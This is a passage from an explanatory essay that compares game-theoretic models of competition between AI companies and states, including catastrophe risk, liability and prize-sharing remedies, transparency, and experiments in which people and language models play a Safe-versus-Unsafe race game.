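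Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Teams that don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, have neither reason to take risks. However, knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, and μ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when they are private.

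This apparent argument against letting countries inspect each other's AI projects depends heavily on the rule that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a lead improve a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. They also found that information can increase or reduce competition, because states compete harder when they discover they are close and less when they discover they are far apart.

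The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also choose only once, so none of them can slow down in response to a rival that does. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms keep advancing a technology until the danger outweighs the expected profit, and out-of-date information about rivals leads them to go further. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements. Their result is therefore a reason to worry about publishing teams' relative positions in a race that nobody can slow, but it gives little reason to oppose inspections that would help slow the race.

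### When competition need not erode safety

Companies in most industries compete and still sell fairly safe products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Customers pay less for a product they know is dangerous, accidents damage the maker's reputation, and courts and regulators can make the maker pay. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, think these incentives are weaker for AI companies, because buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company selling facial recognition, for example, may lose little if a government uses it to suppress dissent.

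They list five conditions that make it easier for competitors to be careful together. Four concern the payoffs in the two-bakery game. It helps if both owners gain more by closing together (the 4), if an owner who closes alone loses less (the 1), if an owner who opens alone gains less (the 5), and if opening together is worse for both (the 2). The fifth is trust, each owner's confidence that the other will close.

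Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is worth much, since a company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer rules. But they choose to analyze pessimistic scenarios, so they assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and that companies care only about profit. They don't believe the second assumption, and point out that many employees care about the effects of what they build.

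Competition can even make companies deploy AI too slowly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or test it first. The two systems are similar, so if one firm deploys, the other learns something about whether its own system is safe. A large first-mover advantage can make both firms rush. But if testing is not very informative, each firm may prefer to wait while the other takes the risk, even when they would earn more in total if both deployed.

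This result assumes that a firm can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty medical chatbot, but not for an AI that nobody can switch off. Liability has a similar limit. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm should pay for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit, so a firm whose profit is a quarter of the total benefit should be liable for a quarter of the harm. A court could enforce that after an ordinary accident, but not after one that killed everyone.

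Another way to make companies more careful is to make losing less painful. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner gives away a share τ of its prize, the teams behave as if their enmity were:

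e(1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

Here w measures how much worse the companies consider the donation than keeping the prize. It is 0 if they like both equally and 1 if they consider the donation as bad as a disaster. Suppose w is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is two months ahead. If the companies pledge half the prize, the leader's safety level rises from 20 to 36 per cent, and if they pledge 80 per cent, it rises to 84 per cent.

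Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by joining, especially when the race is very dangerous, and would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead. They suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that no company has to commit first. They acknowledge that the clause would be hard to enforce, because a company whose AI gives it a decisive advantage might be able to ignore the courts. Its rivals would have to believe, before the race ended, that it would honor the clause anyway. The clause also works only if the winner can share the prize. Companies can share money, but a rival's promise to donate money would do little to reassure a government that fears conquest.

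### More companies and a shared catastrophe

Two economics papers from 2026 revisit the effect of the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

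They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same reasoning made racing the best response to a racing rival in the games between states. Bueno de Mesquita says it may also explain why executives ask for rules while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to neglect safety.

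Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical number, they also use the extra resources to make AGI safer, but above it AGI becomes more dangerous. Limiting every company's computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a possible role for mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project.

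*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to quantify the race. It models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable, and always devotes 5 per cent to safety. Going slower lets safety knowledge build up before the most dangerous models arrive. The table shows some of the results.

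| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two labs race** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five labs race** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule for all labs** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

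The common rule in the table is the one that would be best for the labs. It almost stops capability research, yet takeoff takes only about four times as long, because the model assumes that total computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Even a tiny share for capability research therefore eventually amounts to a lot. A government could probably impose a one-year delay more easily than one of more than four years, but a one-year delay leaves the chance of catastrophe at almost one in two.

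To explain why labs go faster than they would like to go together, Gan calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. He measures danger by a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). A racing lab accepts another month only if it lowers H by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the labs' combined future value that goes to the commercial winner, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. With three labs, r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the total is about 0.083. Under the common rule, the labs would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, because they would lose only time.

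Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest for the prize. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The two also reinforce each other. If the contest is removed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If the externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39 per cent of the improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent.

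The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because the figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements of the real industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that split. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average contribution falls to 44 per cent. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

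The two papers differ on what one careful company can achieve. Dziuda and her co-authors find that if a company can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of three labs nearly stops capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement if the same rule bound all three. A company that wanted most of the benefit would therefore have to get its competitors bound as well.

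Gan's model and *Racing to the Precipice* also reach different conclusions about sharing research. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead by going faster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, equal capabilities are the worst case, because teams with no lead invest nothing in safety. The results differ because those teams can still win by cutting corners, whereas Gan's labs share whatever speed they gain. Real labs would probably publish late and withhold some findings, as Gan notes, so they would have close rivals and still be able to get ahead of them.

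### Can safety help a product sell?

Safety never directly earns a company anything in these models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety only slows a team down, and Gan leaves customers' payments out of the labs' objectives. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers need at least some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world. An assistant that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files is a bad product, so a company has a commercial reason to fix it.

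The model can accommodate this to some extent. Suppose that complete safety still takes 20 months of work, but that better products bring in enough money and staff to save ten months. A two-month lead is now 0.2 instead of 0.1, so with an enmity of 0.5 the leader chooses 40 per cent safety instead of 20. If the work saved all 20 months, safety would not slow development, and the race to the bottom would disappear.

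How far this weakens the result depends on what customers can see. They notice unreliable answers and failed tasks, and a company that fixes these may also learn something about alignment. But customers can't easily tell whether an AI system would still obey people if it were much more capable, so a company could satisfy most of them by training the system to look well behaved, which is what Tegmark accuses the industry of doing. The race models are therefore a poor guide to ordinary reliability, where competition may well help, but their conclusion still applies to precautions against loss of control.

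Even if customers did demand those precautions, some of the benefit could be lost. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, because safer technology makes speed less risky for them. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall to 4 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to reduce the danger somewhat without slowing the race.

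## Does greater shared danger stop a race? Two models that disagree

David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that more danger doesn't slow a race down, although Gan's model, in which labs speed up when their technology becomes safer, might suggest that it would. Tan finds that if a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, a state deciding whether to deploy AGI before its rival will ignore how bad the catastrophe would be. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh come close to the opposite conclusion. They find that enough danger makes endless racing a mistake, even for firms that care only about profit.

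### Why the catastrophe cancels out

Tan models two states that could each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost, I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and worth V. The leader keeps most of this value and the follower gets a share, S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. With probability 1 − π the AGI causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

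Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both. A state that compares leading with following subtracts one payoff from the other, and this term disappears. Leading is better whenever:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan calls the right-hand side the preemption threshold. It doesn't contain D. A state with no rival would instead ask whether it expected to gain anything by deploying, and the answer would be yes only if:

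V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This is the survival threshold, and it rises with D. When V lies between the two thresholds, each state would rather lead than follow, even though it expects a loss from leading. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, and the winner takes everything. The table shows what happens when an aligned AGI is worth 25.

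| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from leading** | −10 | −190 |
| **Payoff from following** | −20 | −200 |
| **Preemption threshold** | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| **Survival threshold** | 37.5 | 262.5 |

Leading is better than following by 10 points in both columns. Both states would get 0 if neither deployed, but the comparison between leading and following doesn't include that outcome. Making the catastrophe ten times worse makes the suicide region ten times wider, because the survival threshold rises while the preemption threshold stays the same.

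Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. Its payoff from waiting is therefore about 0 instead of −(1 − π)D. The damage from nuclear war still counts when the state compares striking with waiting, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a state from its rival's mistakes.

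The result applies to how bad a catastrophe would be, and less well to how likely it is. If the chance of alignment fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the preemption threshold would double to 25, because the leader would be less likely to win anything. Tan expects warning shots, meaning disasters that frighten people without destroying them, to have little effect because they only raise estimates of D. But an accident could also make a government less confident that its own AGI would work, or change what it expects its rival to do. Tan accepts that a disaster could help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

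Tan also shows how a warning shot could make things worse. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI is 80 per cent likely to be aligned and its rival's only 75 per cent. Going first avoids an extra five percentage points of catastrophe risk, which is worth 5 when D is 100. The preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and if D doubled it would fall to zero. So the state that worries most about catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry, if it trusts itself more than its rival. He sees this reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified racing partly by claiming to be safer than the alternatives.

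### Charging the leader or sharing the prize

If D cancels because both states bear it, one remedy is to add a cost that only the leader bears. Tan proposes that a developer put money in a catastrophe bond or an escrow account before deploying AGI, and forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate.

He calculates that the liability should be 2D, because a catastrophe would cost the two states D each. In the example with D at 100, a liability of 200 raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. At that value the two states together break even, so neither would deploy an AGI that made them worse off overall. (Tan's equations charge the leader only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. Under the rule he describes, a developer without a certificate would lose the money for certain, and 40 would be enough.)

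Tan says that this eliminates the suicide region, but by his own definition it doesn't. The liability also raises the leader's survival threshold, to 87.5. Between 62.5 and 87.5, a state would still deploy at an expected loss to itself, for fear of coming second. The liability makes the race less harmful, because the two states together now gain and the liability only transfers money, but it doesn't remove the pressure to go first.

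The other remedy is to give the loser a larger share of the prize. Tan's formula for the share needed is:

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, this share is 40 per cent. The preemption and survival thresholds then both equal 62.5, so sharing eliminates the suicide region. If D is 1,000, the share must rise to about 49 per cent. It never needs to exceed half, because a state that gets half of the prize by following has no reason to lead.

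Both remedies are easier to imagine for companies than for the states in Tan's model. A government can make a company post a bond, but the United States and China would have to agree on who held the money and who issued the certificates. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, so he recommends liability mainly for accidents that people would survive. Sharing the prize between states raises the same difficulty as the windfall clause, because power is harder to share than money.

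### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' maximum speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it passes that limit, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

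Racing means going at full speed forever. Pacing means the two firms advance together, exactly as fast as safety does. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the other chooses when to wait. Profits grow more slowly under pacing, but it avoids the disaster that eventually ends them under racing.

Write g for the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives above the threshold, compares with two cutoffs:

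Lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

Upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is worth the risk to both, and lasting joint restraint is impossible. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets from its own speed alone. If the hazard is larger than this, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, though pacing still is. Between the cutoffs, the firms can end up either racing or pacing.

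The table uses numbers from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with g at 0.5, α at 2, β at 1 and a discount rate of 3. For simplicity, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Payoffs are per unit of a firm's current profit and assume that the firms start level with each other and with safety.

| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
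| **0.4** | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| **0.9** | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| **1.2** | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing, but no perpetual racing |

The middle row resembles the assurance game with the bakeries because neither firm can bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of this case, a firm that is slightly ahead could wait for its rival to catch up. If the rival then kept racing, the firm would earn 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced at once.

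In the bottom row, the danger is great enough for the leader to slow down even if its rival won't. While the leader stays at the safety threshold and the rival is still behind, neither firm faces any risk. That safe period is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up. A firm that is level with its rival can also benefit from stepping back, because the rival then becomes the leader and has its own reason to avoid disaster. In Tan's model, by contrast, a state that steps back gives up the race to a rival that deploys anyway.

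Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing would become possible even with a hazard of 0.4. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to safer technology by speeding up. The results differ because safety research in Gan's model makes every speed less dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the speed at which firms can advance without risk, so firms lose less by staying at that speed.

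In their model, though, firms keep racing if both are already far above the safety threshold, even under the strategy that would otherwise lead them to pace. Waiting for safety to catch up would take too long, and the technology they already have would stay dangerous in the meantime. So firms in the model have the best chance of avoiding a race if they stop early. Nobody knows how to measure how far today's AI is from the threshold, but Pachocki's warning about scaling at full speed suggests that companies may not have much room left.

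### What secrecy does

Between the cutoffs, the threat of a permanent race if either side cheats can sustain pacing, as in the repeated version of the RAND model. This threat works less well if firms can hide what they are building. Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed delay before a new model earns profits, poses a risk and becomes visible to the rival. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts.

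The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. With the numbers in the table, the longest tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain joint pacing however long the delay, because none wants to run ahead of safety even in secret. Below the lower cutoff, even complete openness would not be enough. Transparency is therefore most useful between the two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

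In both models, an AI can do no harm until its developer deploys it. Anyone who doubts that a sealed laboratory could contain AGI will reject this assumption. If secret AI systems are dangerous too, a secret race could cause the disaster before the other firm knows it has started. But a firm that understood this would have less reason to start one.

### What if the rival might hold back?

Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. In the RAND model, enough danger makes cooperation possible. Tan defends his assumption by saying that he is describing a race already under way, whereas the RAND model describes states deciding whether to start one. But if a state has even a small doubt that its rival would deploy, the size of the catastrophe again affects its decision.

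Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if this state holds back, and suppose that both get 0 if neither deploys. With a winner who takes everything, the state should deploy only if:

πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

When q is 1, the right-hand side is zero and D drops out, as Tan says. Otherwise, the larger D is, the surer the state must be that its rival will deploy before it should deploy too. In the example with V at 25 and D at 100, it must be more than 50 per cent sure. If D is 1,000, it must be more than 95 per cent sure.

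*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies a similar doubt about firms. In its model, stopping is permanent, each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, and some firms will never stop. If each firm thinks the other is too unlikely to be willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are willing. But the probability required can be low. With one set of the paper's illustrative numbers, a joint stop becomes possible once each firm thinks the other is about 9 per cent likely to be willing to stop, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium at about 17 per cent. These figures are low because survival is worth far more than the profits from a short race.

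In this model, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm. A firm that will soon find out may prefer to keep going until it knows, and if both firms do this, neither stops. Even faster news can solve the problem, because the firm that stops first then has less time to wait before its rival follows. Partial transparency, which negotiators may offer as an easy first step, could therefore undo a fragile agreement to stop on a fixed date.

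### Does one side's restraint make anyone safer?

In Tan's model, AGI is equally dangerous whichever state deploys it, unless one is more careful, so a state doesn't make anyone safer by letting an equally careful rival go first. Holding back doesn't delay deployment either, because Tan compares leading and following at the same moment, as though the rival would deploy immediately. But he also assumes that more safety research makes AGI more likely to be aligned. If holding back delayed deployment by a year, the chance of alignment would be higher, and following would look better than it does in his equations.

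Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also model two states but let the careful one make the world safer. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses loses some capability but can still win if it is far enough ahead, and its AI is then safe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with winning, each does better to pause even if the other races. If they fear it less and are nearly level, a race is the only stable outcome.

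In between, either both states may be willing to pause if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races for a chance to overtake. A leader's caution could therefore tempt a rival that is less afraid of losing control to race.

The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and one of its co-authors is Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its "moratorium" is also milder than the name suggests, because a state that pauses can still be the first to build superintelligence. Even so, it shows that Tan's result requires that a careful state can do nothing to prevent the catastrophe, not just that the players are states and the catastrophe harms both.

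Fudenberg and Koh take an intermediate position. In their model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. A firm that is level or behind can reduce the danger only by changing what its rival does. In Gan's model, each firm adds its own danger, so any firm that slows down reduces the total. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for firms a few months apart, since an accident could start at any of them.

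### Which race is which?

Deployment is final in Tan's model, so a threat to retaliate cannot deter anyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the race never ends, and firms can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again, which makes their threats credible.

The race between AI companies currently looks more like the second kind. Companies release one AI system after another, customers can switch, and a company that falls behind one month may catch up the next. But the model of this kind of race has only two companies, rather than several, and assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever they do. In reality, companies can neglect it. In Gan's model, labs commit to a speed for the whole period, so a voluntary pledge to go slowly would collapse because each lab would gain by breaking it. Real companies can change course, so a pledge is more promising than Gan's result implies,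 provided that they can see one another's progress in time.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. That seems reasonable for now, because governments can later reverse the decisions they are making about chips, funding and regulation. But governments may be better than companies at hiding a project, especially a military one, and slower to discover a rival's. Under the model, restraint would then be harder to sustain, unless the danger was so great that neither country wanted to cheat.

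Tan's model fits a later moment, when a state has an AGI ready and believes that its rival is about to deploy one. Even then, the model applies only if the winner takes almost the entire prize, which Fearon doubts. The state must also be nearly certain that its rival will go ahead. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which gives some reason to doubt that a rival would go ahead today, but a government might be much less confident of its rival's restraint in the last weeks of a race.

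Tan expects states to behave differently as AGI gets closer. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was years away from AGI, the leader could wait until deployment was worth the risk. If it showed that the rival was close to AGI, a lagging state might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. As in the repeated RAND model, an agreement would be easier to keep while AGI is distant, but governments may then think the danger is too small to justify one.

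## Experiments with people and language models in race games

Tan expects a state that is losing a race to rush out an unsafe system. That would be hard to test on states, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar idea on people playing for a few pounds each. A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the same game.

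### The rules

Two players each run a company in a technological race. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, and then see what the other chose. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and if they tie, each gets 50.

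At the end of the race, the winner, or each player in a tie, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in it. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 90, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 45 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser runs no risk of a setback, however often they chose Unsafe.

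The table shows what a player can expect to earn if both players make the same choice in every round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe against a Safe rival** | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| **Safe against an Unsafe rival** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| **Both Unsafe** | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60 and 90 per cent, Safe becomes the better reply to a Safe rival, which makes this an assurance game. A prisoner's dilemma would need a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 per cent, which the experiment did not include.

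Players who can vary their choices have a further reason to play Unsafe, because doing so just once beats a rival who always plays Safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

The players start level, so a company can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often, and the company that does so always wins. The game therefore cannot test Amodei's hope that democracies would use a lead to be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the leader starts with an advantage and can use it to take precautions.

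### When unsafe play should spread

The game derives from a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) in *To regulate or not*. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players tend to copy others who have earned more, with occasional errors, rather than work out the best strategy. The researchers then calculate which strategies become common. Some players are always Safe, some are always Unsafe, and some start Safe and then copy their rival's last move.

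The results for a short race, where the final prize is much larger than anything a company earns along the way, follow from two comparisons. Unsafe development is s times as fast as Safe development, and a company that always cuts corners has a probability p of a setback. If we count the prize as 1 and divide by the time it takes to win, two Safe companies get 1/2 each and two Unsafe companies get s(1 − p)/2 each. An Unsafe company facing a Safe one gets s(1 − p), and its rival gets almost nothing.

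The companies are better off if all of them are Safe when:

p > 1 − 1/s

But Safe play spreads only if it earns more than Unsafe play against an even mix of Safe and Unsafe rivals, which requires:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safety but the population drifts into unsafe play. They recommend regulation there, and warn that below 33 per cent it would hold back useful innovation. That warning is based only on what the racers earn, so it does not apply to a technology that could harm everyone else.

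In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, so caution does better. At a 60 per cent risk, Unsafe players dominate a short race, but Safe players and those who copy their rivals dominate a long one. Competition should therefore be most dangerous when companies expect to reach AGI soon.

For their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth type of player, who starts Unsafe and then copies the rival. Pham and colleagues report that in the main version of this model, simulated players choose Safe about 1 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 2 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent, and 98 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent.

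### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment, and based their main analysis on 338. The prize for winning was worth £2. From the second round on, people chose Safe 36 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 44 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. They chose Safe far more often than the simulated players did when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and far less often when it was 90 per cent.

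Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. They also measured each person's appetite for risk by offering a choice of gambles, and this measure did not predict how that person would play.

The difference between the 10 per cent group and the others is barely statistically significant, and it may have nothing to do with risk. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. In the analyses that adjust for nationality, age and sex, the level of risk has no significant effect.

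Many players may have chosen Unsafe because they expected their rival to play it throughout, and not simply because they ignored the danger. Against such a rival, the best reply is to play Unsafe in every round at 60 per cent risk, and in all but one round at 90 per cent. The single Safe round leaves the player half a step behind and therefore free of any setback. Over nine rounds, this earns about 17 points, compared with 6.8 for always playing Unsafe. But the mistrust lowered earnings, since two people who always played Unsafe could expect to earn less than half as much as two who always played Safe.

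The rival's last move seemed to matter more. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe. This is how people should behave in an assurance game. However, some pairs may have played more aggressively than others from the start. In a second analysis, which accounts for each pair's general level of aggression, the estimated effect is less than half as large and falls just short of statistical significance.

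The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. But the pattern reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. These results only slightly support Tan's prediction about desperate laggards. The researchers acknowledge that they found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

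Tegmark's Future of Life Institute paid for part of the research. The results were disappointing, so it is hard to suspect the researchers of tailoring them to please a funder. A bigger concern is that Han co-wrote all three academic papers discussed here, and nobody independent has yet repeated the experiment.

### How language models played

Pham and colleagues had each language model play against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Safe 83 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 67 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano's 46 per cent was close to the human figure of 44 per cent. Google's three Gemini models chose Safe least often, between 17 and 27 per cent of the time.

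The next table gives the share of Safe choices at each level of risk for the five models for which Pham and colleagues report this breakdown. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

| Share of Safe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| **Evolutionary model** | 1% | 2% | 98% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 88% | 85% | 86% |
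| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 42% | 50% | 43% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 16% | 29% | 37% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while people hardly did. Claude Opus 5 responded more strongly than the Gemini models, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Its average implies that it also mostly chose Safe at 60 per cent. If so, it made the choices that earn the most for two identical players, though that doesn't show that it worked this out.

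People also differed from one another much more than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among people. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two of them. GPT-5.4-nano matches the human average, but it is not a good stand-in for a group of humans because its copies vary less. More than half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

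A short instruction describing the company's executive as a risk-taker, rather than as someone who avoids risk, lowered the share of Safe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a government or company asked an AI for advice on whether to race, the answer might depend heavily on how the request was worded.

Playing against a copy makes careful models look more careful than they might be against other opponents. GPT-5-nano mostly faced a rival that was also playing Safe, while the people in the experiment faced strangers. These races don't show whether Claude would stay careful against Gemini, a matchup that would be closer to a race between different companies.

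It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven in the main comparison. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Its play also depended on the story around the game: it never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories with identical rules. Larger models probably do better, though five of the seven are lighter, cheaper versions of their makers' models.

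Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Safe 84, 73 and 78 per cent of the time, respectively. GPT-5.4-nano did so 16, 13 and 16 per cent of the time, down from about 45 per cent with two players. But adding players also changed the payoffs. The companies split a fixed reward of 4 points per round, and each still loses 1 point for playing Safe, so when everyone plays Safe, each company gains 1 point per round with two players but loses 0.2 points with five. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a more crowded race is more dangerous, as most of the earlier models predict.

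### If a setback hit both players

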